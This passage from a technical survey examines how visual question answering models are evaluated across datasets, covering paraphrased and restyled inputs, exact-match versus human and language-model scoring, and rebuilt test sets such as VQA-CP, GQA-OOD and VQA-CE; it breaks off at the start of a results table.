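Scores on edited photographs are harder to interpret without a model trained on such photographs for comparison. Huang and colleagues tested PaliGemma on IV-VQA, a set of photographs from which software removed an object irrelevant to the question. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, the model scored 94.43 on IV-VQA and 86.29 on VQA v2's ordinary validation questions. Removing an irrelevant object is unlikely to make a question that much easier, so the IV-VQA questions were probably easier to begin with, and the two scores don't show how the editing affected accuracy.

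Comparing a model's answers to the same question before and after a change avoids this problem. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted photographs sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the edge around to the other side. At least one shift changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, for 17 percent of the images. For two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 19 and 17 percent on a sample of 560 images. Any single shift changed only 6 to 8 percent of the answers. Some changes may have corrected a mistake, so these figures measure instability, not lost accuracy.

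### Changing only the wording of the questions

For the opposite test, Zhang and colleagues kept the CLEVR images and used the language model T5 to paraphrase the questions. They had fine-tuned T5 on pairs of Quora questions with the same meaning but different wording. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on the original images and questions. NSCL is missing because the code for its question parser was not public.

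| Model | Paraphrased questions | Restyled images (style 1) | Restyled images (style 2) | Paraphrased and style 1 | Paraphrased and style 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 52.2 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 28.1 | 37.9 |
| TbD | 52.9 | 55.7 | 70.4 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| Relation Network | 49.6 | 20.5 | 46.2 | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| LXMERT | 53.4 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 40.5 |

Every model dropped more than 40 points when the questions were paraphrased. If the paraphrases kept the questions' meaning, this would mean that the models depended on the exact wording of CLEVR's templates at least as much as on the look of its images. But Zhang and colleagues report checking only the restyled images, not the paraphrases. They also did not train a model on the paraphrased questions to see how many were still answerable.

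Both omissions matter because CLEVR questions are long and exact. In "How many small cubes are left of the metal sphere?", losing the word "small" can change the answer, and Quora's everyday questions would do little to train a language model to preserve such details. The four models' scores differ by up to 35 points on restyled images but by less than 4 on paraphrased questions, as one would expect if many of the paraphrases no longer matched their answers. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the loss comes from the models.

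Rewording VQA v2 questions lowered a newer model's score much less. Huang and colleagues tested PaliGemma on VQA-Rephrasings, which provides three alternative wordings of each question. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, it scored 78.90, about 7 points below its score on the ordinary validation questions. It had already scored 4 points lower on the rephrased questions before fine-tuning, so training on VQA v2 can't be the only reason for the difference.

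Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten rephrasings of each question in NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version of 67 percent of the questions. It was right on 85 percent of these, compared with 78.7 percent of all questions, which implies about 66 percent for the rest. Many of the changed answers were therefore probably to questions that were hard for the model in any wording, though some rephrasings may also have changed the meaning.

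### Combining one dataset's images with another's questions

Restyling and rewording produce artificial differences, which may not resemble those between real datasets. *CrossVQA* (Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate the real differences between VQA v2 and VizWiz by creating the two missing combinations, VQA v2-style questions about VizWiz photographs and VizWiz-style questions about VQA v2 photographs.

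Researchers trained a transformer on VQA v2 and VizWiz to write a question and its answers for a given image. One input indicates which dataset the image and question came from, so the researchers could give the trained model a VizWiz photograph with the indicator set to VQA v2, or the reverse. Other inputs suggested the question's first two words and likely answers, which made the questions more varied. For one photograph of several men, the VQA v2 setting produced "What color is the man's tie?" and the VizWiz setting "Can you please tell me how many men are in the picture?"

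To check whether the generated questions matched the intended style, Akula and colleagues compared word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when every word is equally common in both sets of questions. The real VQA v2 and VizWiz questions differ by 0.57, while the generated questions differ from the real ones they imitate by only 0.06 to 0.11.

Three crowd workers judged each of 3,000 samples. They found 98 percent of the VQA v2-style questions relevant to photographs from VQA v2, but only 70 percent relevant to photographs from VizWiz. Across the six combinations, the generated answers were correct for 52 to 75 percent of the questions. The workers replaced wrong answers, and Akula and colleagues discarded questions that at least two workers considered irrelevant.

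They then used the questions that passed to test three models trained on VQA v2. They also included photographs from Open Images, which has a wider range of objects than COCO.

| Images from | Question style | LXMERT | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 50.5 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| Open Images | VQA v2 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

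For ViLBERT, changing the question style lowers the score by 4.7 points, while changing the images lowers it by 35.9 points for VizWiz and 17.7 for Open Images. The other two models show the same pattern. Akula and colleagues conclude that differences between images matter more than differences between questions.

The images clearly made a large difference, but these drops are not cross-dataset gaps, because each row is a different test and no model was trained on the new combinations. The VizWiz photographs may be harder for any model. The best models at the time scored 54.7 on VizWiz's own test and 71.0 on VQA v2's, and whatever caused that gap probably also caused part of the 35.9-point drop. Difficulty alone can't explain why a ViLBERT fine-tuned on VizWiz also did much worse on the clearer photographs from VQA v2 and Open Images, but that model may have learned to answer "unanswerable"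 too often, as other models trained on VizWiz did.

New images also require new answers. A photograph of an unusual object leads to questions about that object, whose name may not be on an answer list made from VQA v2. Some of the drop on Open Images could therefore come from missing answers rather than from failing to recognize what the photographs show.

The conclusion also depends on which datasets are compared. Chao and colleagues found that their datasets differed mostly in their questions and answers, but those datasets all used similar photographs.

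Rendered scenes allow tighter control because the software that draws a scene can also compute the correct answers. *Super-CLEVR* (2022) uses these scenes to vary four factors separately: the visual complexity of the images, the amount of redundant detail in the questions, how often each concept appears, and which concepts appear together.

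## How much of the drop is a scoring error

The cross-dataset gaps on open-ended questions are all measured by comparing answer strings. Unlike a model trained on another dataset, a model trained on the test set's own dataset has been trained on thousands of examples of how its annotators phrase their answers. Part of a gap could therefore come from correct answers that are marked wrong because they are phrased differently.

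### Conventions a transferred model has not learned

Agrawal and colleagues found that a model trained on VQA v2 got no credit for answering "table" to a "Where is" question in Visual Genome because the reference answer was "on table". It also scored 0 for describing the weather as "sunny" when the reference was "clear". On GQA, a model trained on Visual Genome gave answers that were too specific to match the reference, such as "snowboarder" or "man on left" instead of "man". Even a missing plural can reduce the score to 0, as when a model answered "kite" and the annotators had written "kites".

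Such cases seem to be common, judging by the answers that lowered transferred models' scores the most. For models trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual Genome, "daytime" was among the five most damaging answers in all five versions examined, and "in sky" in three of them. For models trained on Visual Genome and tested on VizWiz, "grey" was the most damaging answer in four of the five versions. Spelling may be one reason, since a model that answers "gray" gets no credit unless an annotator used the same spelling.

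Exact matching can create a gap between two equally accurate models. Suppose a model trained on the dataset it is tested on and a model transferred from another dataset each answer 60 percent of the test questions correctly. If exact matching rejects 5 percent of the first model's correct answers and 25 percent of the second's, they score 57 and 45 percent, a 12-point gap that reflects only a difference in phrasing.

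### What people thought of the answers

To measure this effect, Agrawal and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge the answers of ViLBERT's classification and generative versions, each trained on VQA v2, GQA or Visual Genome. They used 10,000 random questions from each of these datasets and 1,440 from VizWiz. Five workers judged each answer as correct or incorrect after seeing the photograph and the question, but not the reference answers. An answer counted as correct if at least four of them accepted it.

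Human scoring raised accuracy by as much as 33.5 points. ViLBERT's generative version gained more than its classification version on all four test sets, presumably because it words its answers more freely. The classification version had usually scored higher under exact matching, but the generative version scored higher on every test set when people judged the answers. At least part of the apparent advantage of choosing answers from a list therefore came from the scoring rule.

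On most test sets, including VQA v2 and GQA, human scoring raised the scores of models trained on another dataset more than those of models trained on the same dataset. This narrowed the gaps, but the models trained on another dataset still did worse.

The study can't show how much of the gap on VizWiz is a scoring error. Agrawal and colleagues did not have people rate models trained on VizWiz, because those models answer "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" so often. This leaves no human-rated in-dataset score for comparison. Agrawal and colleagues also left out the unanswerable VizWiz questions, which accounted for most of the gap in the original VizWiz tests.

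The human scores also have problems. The workers split three to two on 32 percent of the questions. Some of these answers were defensible but vague, such as "bathroom" for "Where is the toilet paper?", where the reference was "on sink". Other questions made little sense, such as "What kind of furniture is playing a game?" The four-vote rule counts all these splits as wrong answers, so human accuracy would have been higher under a simple majority vote.

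Agrawal and colleagues also excluded some workers whose judgments looked unreliable, using poor agreement with the automatic scores as one sign. They checked samples before excluding anyone, but the exclusions could still have pulled the human scores toward the automatic ones.

Human scoring lowered accuracy in three cases: the in-dataset tests on GQA and VQA v2, and the test on VQA v2 of a model trained on GQA. The gap between in-dataset and cross-dataset accuracy on these two test sets therefore narrowed partly because in-dataset scores fell.

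Agrawal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors in the reference answers. For "How many spots are on this animal?", five of the ten VQA v2 annotators had written "100", so a model that gave this answer got full marks, but four of the five workers rejected it. Depending on the model and test, at least four workers rejected an answer with full or nearly full automatic marks for only 48 to 128 of about 10,000 questions. This could lower accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so any larger drop probably came mainly from split votes.

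### Scoring answers with a language model

Having people judge every answer is slow and expensive. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, proposed using a language model as the judge instead. Their method, LAVE, gives the judge the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, but not the image. The prompt also contains eight worked examples. In one, the reference answers describe the people in a picture as "sitting", and "they are resting" gets partial credit because people who sit are often, but not always, resting.

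The judge writes a short justification and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes the score

s = (r − 1) / 2.

An answer can score 0, 0.5 or 1. Before passing the reference answers to the judge, the method removes any that occur less than a quarter as often as the most common one.

Mañas and colleagues compared LAVE with human ratings of about 22,000 answers. Five people again rated each answer, but this time an answer got half a mark if two or three of them accepted it. Across all the answers, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.60 for exact matching and 0.69 for LAVE with GPT-3.5 as the judge. With the open models Flan-T5 and Vicuna as judges, LAVE reached 0.65 and 0.64.

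The table shows some of the results. The researchers tested BLIP, a vision-language model, on datasets other than the one it was fine-tuned on. They tested BLIP-2, a later model, without fine-tuning it on any of the datasets. OK-VQA is a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge.

| Model | Tested on | Exact matching | LAVE with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, trained on VQA v2 | Visual Genome | 0.42 | 0.58 |
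| BLIP, trained on VQA v2 | OK-VQA | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| BLIP, trained on Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BLIP, trained on Visual Genome | OK-VQA | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 | VQA v2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 0.49 | 0.61 |

LAVE clearly improves on exact matching in only one of the four cross-dataset tests, the Visual Genome one. It helps BLIP-2 about as much on that test, so the improvement probably comes mainly from Visual Genome having only one reference answer per question. On the other three tests, exact matching does as well as LAVE or slightly better.

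Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the number of wrong answers. BLIP's answers had an average human score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for those of BLIP-2 and PromptCap, another model tested without fine-tuning. Exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, whereas a language model accepts some of them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

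In the study by Mañas and colleagues, exact matching erred mostly by scoring acceptable answers too low. It gave less than half a mark to 16.33 percent of the answers even though at least four of the five people accepted them. Only 1.72 percent of the answers got a high automatic score when nearly everyone rejected them. The study does not give the cross-dataset gap under human scoring, because it did not have people rate BLIP on the dataset it was trained on.

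Mañas and colleagues sorted 400 wrongly rejected answers from BLIP-2 and PromptCap by cause. The table lists the seven most common categories, and an answer can belong to more than one.

| Why exact matching rejected the answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several valid answers | 34.25% | Ski poles are for "balance" or "pushing" |
| More or less detail than the reference | 27.75% | "on the right" and "right" |
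| Synonym | 21.0% | "no entry" and "do not enter" |
| Vague question or generic answer | 18.0% | "many" for a number of sheep |
| The human raters were wrong | 8.25% | |
| Another form of the same word | 5.75% | "rectangular" and "rectangle" |
| Broader or narrower term | 5.0% | "vegetables" and "carrots" |

A judge that reads only text can recognize a synonym, but it may not be able to tell whether a different answer also fits the photograph. Mañas and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found that 12 could not be judged without the image and that the image would have helped with another 11.

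The judge, GPT-3.5, also had difficulty with yes/no questions, where its scores had a 0.88 correlation with human ratings, compared with 0.91 for exact matching. One reason is that 38 percent of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among their reference answers.

### How often newer judges are wrong

Newer language models make better judges. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-Chat to re-check more than 37,000 answers that the official scoring rules of six benchmarks had marked as wrong. They compared its decisions with human judgments on 570 of these answers. People agreed with 97.6 percent of its decisions to accept an answer, and it accepted 95.5 percent of the answers they considered acceptable. A second language model made the same decision as DeepSeek-Chat on 89.5 percent of the full set.

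The size of the scoring error varied greatly between benchmarks. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, DeepSeek-Chat accepted 21 to 48 percent of each model's answers that had been marked wrong, raising the six models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. For example, "Air France" had been marked wrong because the reference answer was spelled "Airfrance". On machine-written questions about charts, most of which have numerical answers, the four open models gained at most half a point. The same score on two benchmarks can therefore reflect different shares of correct answers, which is another reason to measure a cross-dataset gap on a single test set.

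The scoring error does not cancel out completely even when models are compared on the same test set. On ST-VQA, the corrections differed by up to 3.3 points between models. Ye and colleagues did not compare models trained on different VQA datasets, and the difference could be larger for a model that has learned only one dataset's way of answering.

Exact matching is even less suitable for longer answers. In *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark with free-form answers, exact matching marked none of the correct answers in a sample of 250 as correct. GPT-5.4's grades matched human grades on 93.2 percent of the same sample.

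Other studies found weaker agreement, and the judges erred in both directions. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with people on only 82 percent of VQA answers, and the disagreements were mostly due to GPT-4o being too strict. For example, it rejected "1010" as the time on a 24-hour clock because the colon was missing. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) attributes most of its judge's errors to superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency.

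A judge's errors may also cluster on particular questions. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on visual questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Scores from Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge, correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of individual answers, compared with 0.37 to 0.45 for measures such as word overlap. But it tended to misjudge the same questions whichever model had answered them, and the researchers found no pattern that explained why. Adding more models to a comparison would not average out these errors.

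Judges can also disregard the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the reference answers in text-only question answering and told the judges to mark against the new ones. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell by as much as 48.7 points, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points. A VQA judge that can't see the photograph usually has less knowledge that could conflict with the reference, but the same problem could arise on questions about general facts.

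Showing the judge the image may not improve scoring much. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked vision-language models which of two answers about an image was better. Removing the image lowered their accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. The judges tended to choose the more informative answer even when it was wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4o was 59.0 points less accurate when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. This bias may be weaker in ordinary VQA scoring, where the judge marks a short answer against a reference instead of choosing between two answers without one.

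### What a re-scored gap can be blamed on

Replacing exact matching with a more lenient judge can shrink a gap for two reasons, and only one of them is a correction. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, r the share of correct answers that the scoring method rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

With exact matching, f is small, but r can be higher for a transferred model, which exaggerates the gap. A good judge lowers r for both models and so removes much of this exaggeration. But it may also raise f, which helps the less accurate model more because it has more wrong answers to be accepted. If r and f are the same for both models,

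measured gap = (1 − r − f) × true gap.

A language-model judge that rejects 5 percent of correct answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones would shrink a true accuracy gap of 20 points to 17. A smaller gap under such a judge therefore does not by itself show that exact matching exaggerated the gap. Researchers also need to measure the judge's two error rates against human judgments, separately for the in-dataset and the transferred model.

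Exact matching can't explain the gap that remained when people rated ViLBERT's answers, because the raters never saw the reference answers. The gap may partly reflect failures of vision, but unfamiliar question forms and answer priors from the training data also produce wrong answers that a change in scoring wouldn't fix.

An accepted answer does not show that the model used the image. ViLBERT answered "helmet" for a bareheaded skateboarder. If the skateboarder had been wearing one, the answer would have been right, and a human rater could not have known that it was a guess.

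## Test sets rebuilt to break known shortcuts

Researchers can regroup or select questions within a single dataset, instead of using a second one, so that a particular shortcut stops working. Because the training and test sets share question writers and annotators, unfamiliar phrasing is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

### Changing the answers within each question type

The best-known rebuilt test, VQA-CP ("changing priors"), targets the answer prior. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) created it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by rearranging VQA v1 and v2 into new training and test sets.

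VQA-CP v2 reuses the 658,111 public training and validation questions of VQA v2, grouped by correct answer and question type (one of 65 standard openings). "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog is in another. Software assigns each group whole to either the training set or the test set. It puts a group in the test set, checks which words of that group's question type and answer the training set still lacks, and adds to the training set the group that covers the most of them. It repeats these steps until the test set holds about a third of the data, then puts the remaining groups in the training set.

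VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and no combination of question type and correct answer occurs in both sets. In VQA-CP v1, for example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The 1,000 most common training answers in v2 still cover 95.72 percent of the test answers. At least 97 percent of the test photographs also appear in training, because the public part of VQA v2 has only 123,287 photographs and about 121,000 of them are in the VQA-CP v2 training set.

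Agrawal and colleagues trained each model once on VQA v2 and once on VQA-CP v2, and tested each version on the matching test questions.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Network with the question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Simple network with question and image | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Stacked Attention Network (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 |
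| Neural Module Network | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

A model that always gave the most common training answer would score zero on VQA-CP if annotators never disagreed. The models that use the image also lost 23 to 32 points, so they too must have relied heavily on how common each answer was in training.

The two columns report scores on different test questions, so these drops are not cross-dataset gaps. Published scores by answer type imply that about 29 percent of VQA-CP v2 test questions are yes/no, compared with nearly 38 percent in VQA v2. If MCB had kept its VQA v2 accuracy on each answer type, it would have scored about 57.2 on VQA-CP v2, so the different mix of answer types explains only about 2.5 points of its 23.4-point drop.

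VQA-CP also changes the training data in a way that strengthens the shortcut. If all the "yes" questions of one type go to training and all the "no" questions go to the test, a model can get every training question of that type right without using the image. VQA v2's paired photographs had discouraged this, but the regrouping often separates the pairs. VQA-CP therefore tests models after training that strongly rewards guessing from the question, so it may exaggerate how much they guess after ordinary training.

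### Pretrained models and a model built for the test

The 2022 study by Agrawal and colleagues also tested models on VQA-CP. ViLBERT's accuracy was about 24 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, and versions of ALBEF lost 21.8 to 25.6 points. The most accurate version, the generative ALBEF pretrained on 14 million images, fell from 72.1 to 49.6. Pretraining on captioned images reduced the generative version's drop from 24.8 points to 22.5 but increased the classification version's drop from 23.9 to 25.1.

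The study compared these models with CF-VQA, an older type of network designed to counter language bias. The study's results table evidently swaps CF-VQA's two scores, since it lists 53.6 on VQA v2 and 63.5 on VQA-CP, the harder test. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model, reports 63.54 on VQA v2 and 53.55 on VQA-CP, a drop of 10 points.

CF-VQA has three branches, which score each possible answer from the question alone (q), the image alone (v) and the two together (k). An ordinary model would pick the answer with the highest combined score. CF-VQA first subtracts what the question would have contributed by itself:

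score = log σ(q + v + k) − log σ(q + 2c),

where σ squeezes a number to between 0 and 1, and c is a learned constant that stands in for each of the two missing scores. Suppose that c is 0 and the question is about the color of some green bananas. For "yellow", q is 3 and v + k is 0. For "green", q is −1 and v + k is 2. An ordinary model would answer "yellow", since 3 is more than 1. After the subtraction, "yellow" scores 0 and "green" scores 1, so CF-VQA gets it right.

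The subtraction can also favor an answer just because it was rare in training. Suppose the image supports "yes" and "no" equally (v + k = 1 for both), but the question favors "yes" (q = 2) over "no" (q = −2). Then "yes" scores 0.08 and "no" scores 0.81. Preferring the rarer answer in this way would usually be a mistake, but it is often correct on VQA-CP.

The results by answer type suggest that this matters. Niu and colleagues built this version of CF-VQA on UpDn, the 2017 challenge winner.

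| Model and test | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn on VQA-CP v2 | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| CF-VQA on VQA-CP v2 | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 |
| CF-VQA on VQA v2 | 63.54 | 82.51 | 43.96 | 54.30 |

CF-VQA's entire improvement over UpDn comes from yes/no questions, where its accuracy is almost 9 points higher on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. Better use of the image would not explain higher accuracy on the test that was meant to be harder. More likely, the model still guesses from the question, but now picks the answer that was less common in training.

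### How far guessing can go

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* how easily a method can exploit this reversal. They found that most methods published for VQA-CP relied on knowing how its answers had been rearranged. Almost all also used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Researchers usually retrained a method on VQA v2 to show that it still worked on ordinary questions, so the two scores came from different models.

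To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless baselines. One guesses at random, weighting each answer by the inverse of its frequency in training. If 90 percent of the training answers for a question type are "yes" and 10 percent are "no", "yes" gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and "no" gets 1/0.1 = 10, so the baseline guesses "no" 90 percent of the time. Another takes a trained UpDn model and discards its highest-scoring answer.

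A third, RandImg, is closer to the published methods. It also trains UpDn on copies of the training questions paired with the wrong photographs, and penalizes the model for giving high scores to the original answers. The first column below gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training data, where the answer frequencies are the same as in training.

| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test: all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
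|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| UpDn without its top answer | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| RandImg | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

Inverted guessing uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the photograph. Yet on both yes/no and number questions, it beat every published method that Teney and colleagues list. Using it for those questions and the ordinary UpDn for all others would give an overall score of about 56, higher than either CF-VQA or the best ALBEF.

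RandImg also shows how retraining can hide the accuracy that such methods lose. When retrained on VQA v2, it scores 57.24, only 2.7 points below UpDn. But the model that did so well on the VQA-CP test is 10.5 points less accurate than UpDn on the held-out training questions. CF-VQA also seems to gain accuracy on the VQA-CP test at the expense of accuracy on held-out questions. Two of its four versions scored about 66 percent on held-out yes/no questions, while Teney and colleagues' UpDn scored 79.45.

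Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of question and focusing on answers other than yes, no or a number, which are much harder to guess. With a weaker penalty, RandImg improved on those answers from 43.95 to 45.99 but lost 2.3 points on the held-out questions. They take this as a sign of a small but real improvement in generalization.

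### When looking at the wrong place helps just as much

HINT and SCR, two methods for VQA-CP, use human guidance to train UpDn to be more sensitive to the parts of an image that matter for the question. HINT gets this guidance from human attention maps, and SCR gets it from written explanations. Both methods raised UpDn's accuracy by 8 to 10 points, which looked like evidence that it had learned to use the image.

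In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with bad guidance. In one version, they reversed the importance scores so that the model learned to attend to irrelevant regions. In others, they assigned the scores at random.

| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
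| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changing during training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

UpDn without guidance scored 40.1. The differences between good and bad guidance were not statistically significant, and versions of the same method given different guidance were right or wrong on the same questions about 90 percent of the time or more. Relevant guidance made the models somewhat better at relying on the right region, but the most influential region was still outside the three most relevant for 70 percent of HINT's correct answers and 80 percent of SCR's.

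Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training helps by making the model fit its training data less closely, so it partly forgets the priors. The model's accuracy on VQA-CP's own training questions fell from 84.0 percent to between 69.6 and 75.9 percent. To test the explanation, they replaced the guidance with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, toward zero. Applying the penalty to 1 percent of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent.

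Later studies support the idea of guidance, though not these results. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, trained models to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to give low-confidence answers when given only irrelevant regions, and to ignore changes in irrelevant regions. They also rewarded agreement with people about which regions mattered. Accuracy rose by up to 4.7 points on a test with shifted answer frequencies. Random guidance did not produce this improvement. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to a model often lack the relevant content. When they do, even good guidance directs the model to the wrong information. Correcting for this made guidance methods much more effective.

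Good guidance can therefore help, but a higher score on VQA-CP doesn't show that the guidance helped. Checking where a model looks also can't replace testing it on shifted data. Ying and colleagues found that such checks, made on ordinary questions, predicted accuracy on shifted questions no better than accuracy on ordinary questions did.

### Scoring rare answers separately

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark designed to avoid several of VQA-CP's problems. It leaves GQA's training set unchanged and divides some of GQA's test questions into those with common answers and those with rare ones. Researchers can therefore test the same trained model on both groups, and they have a validation set for choosing settings.

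What counts as rare depends on the context. GQA already sorts its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the color of roses. For each group, Kervadec and colleagues calculate how evenly the answers are spread:

evenness = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log d,

where p(a) is the share of answer a and d is the number of different answers. The result is 1 when all answers are equally common, and they keep only groups below 0.9. Within these, an answer is rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

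Suppose a group has ten questions, eight answered "red", one "white" and one "yellow". Its evenness is 0.58, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 3.3 times on average, which sets the limit for rare answers at 4, so "white" and "yellow" are rare and "red" is common. Applying this method to all of GQA gives 51,045 validation questions, 17,163 of them with rare answers. The smaller set used for the main results has 2,796 questions, 1,063 of them with rare answers.

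| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the question only | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| BAN | 51.9 | 47.2 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Meta Module Network | 55.5 | 48.0 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |

Models that use the image drop by about 5 to 8 points, much less than on VQA-CP. This is partly because the limit for counting an answer as rare is generous, and accuracy falls much further on the rarest answers. Sampling error on 1,063 questions is about 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

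Questions with rare answers could simply be harder, so Kervadec and colleagues checked that the score on them responds to bias in the training data. They trained UpDn on GQA's balanced training set and on the original one, which has stronger priors. The model trained on the balanced set scored 60.7 on all questions and 24.6 on those with the rarest answers. The model trained on the original set scored 59.8 and 18.3, so the more biased data lowered the score by 0.9 points overall and by 6.3 points on the rarest answers.

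When the correct answer was rare, LXMERT instead gave one of the common answers for that group of questions 25 percent of the time, or 42 percent under a stricter definition of rare. A model that received GQA's list of objects instead of the photograph was almost equally accurate on common and rare answers. Models may therefore fall back on common answers partly because they fail to recognize what is in the picture. However, the comparison favors the model with the list, because GQA's software wrote the questions from the same annotations as the list.

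### Finding questions on which simple rules fail

A shortcut can also involve the image. If a question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, "tennis" is a good guess, but it would be wrong if the question were about the soccer field in the background. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for such rules and built a test called VQA-CE (for "counterexamples") from the questions on which the rules fail.

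They reduced each training example to a set of question words, the labels an object detector gave the photograph, and the answer. A program then searched for combinations of words and objects that occurred about eight times or more and went with the same answer in at least 30 percent of cases. Removing redundant rules left about 1.12 million, roughly 90 percent of which combined words with objects. The tennis rule was right for 98 percent of the 667 training examples it applied to, and equally often on the validation set.

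Dancette and colleagues then divided VQA v2's 214,354 validation questions into three groups. At least one applicable rule gives the correct answer to 147,681 "easy" questions, every applicable rule is wrong on 63,298 counterexamples, and no rule applies to the remaining 3,375. Researchers can test any model trained on VQA v2 on these questions without retraining it.

| Model | All | Easy | Counterexamples |
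|---|---|---|---|
| The rules combined | 42.26 | 61.13 | 0.00 |
| Network with the question only | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 77.65 | 32.91 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 |

The rules ignore word order and the positions of objects, yet together they score 42 percent on the full validation set. ViLBERT scores 28.5 points lower on the counterexamples, but not necessarily because it follows the rules. The counterexamples are questions on which every rule fails, so they are likely to be unusual or ambiguous, and fewer of them have yes/no answers. They would probably be harder for any model, and there is no human score for comparison.

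A model's agreement with a rule is stronger evidence of a shortcut when the rule's answer is wrong. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "this", "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a skateboard. UpDn and ViLBERT both gave that answer all 31 times the rule applied in the validation set, including the four times it was wrong. But Dancette and colleagues chose, from a very large number of rules, the ones that best matched the models, so these examples don't show how often models behave this way.

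### Whether improvements carry over from one rebuilt test to another

A method that makes a model use the image better should help on all of these tests. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) added nine more, called VQA-VS, in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. They randomly divided VQA v2's questions into 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for testing. They then selected the test questions whose answers were rare given a particular cue, such as the question type, a keyword, the main object in the photograph, or a combination of these.

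UpDn scored 65.20 on the full test, 32.43 when the answer was rare for the question type, and 33.39 when it was rare for the main object. The table shows how many points several methods gain or lose relative to their base model on each rebuilt test. RUBi and LMH add a separate component that learns the prior during training, then remove that component afterward. CSS adds training examples with important words or objects hidden, and SSL adds questions with mismatched images.

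| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | VQA-VS, average of nine | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
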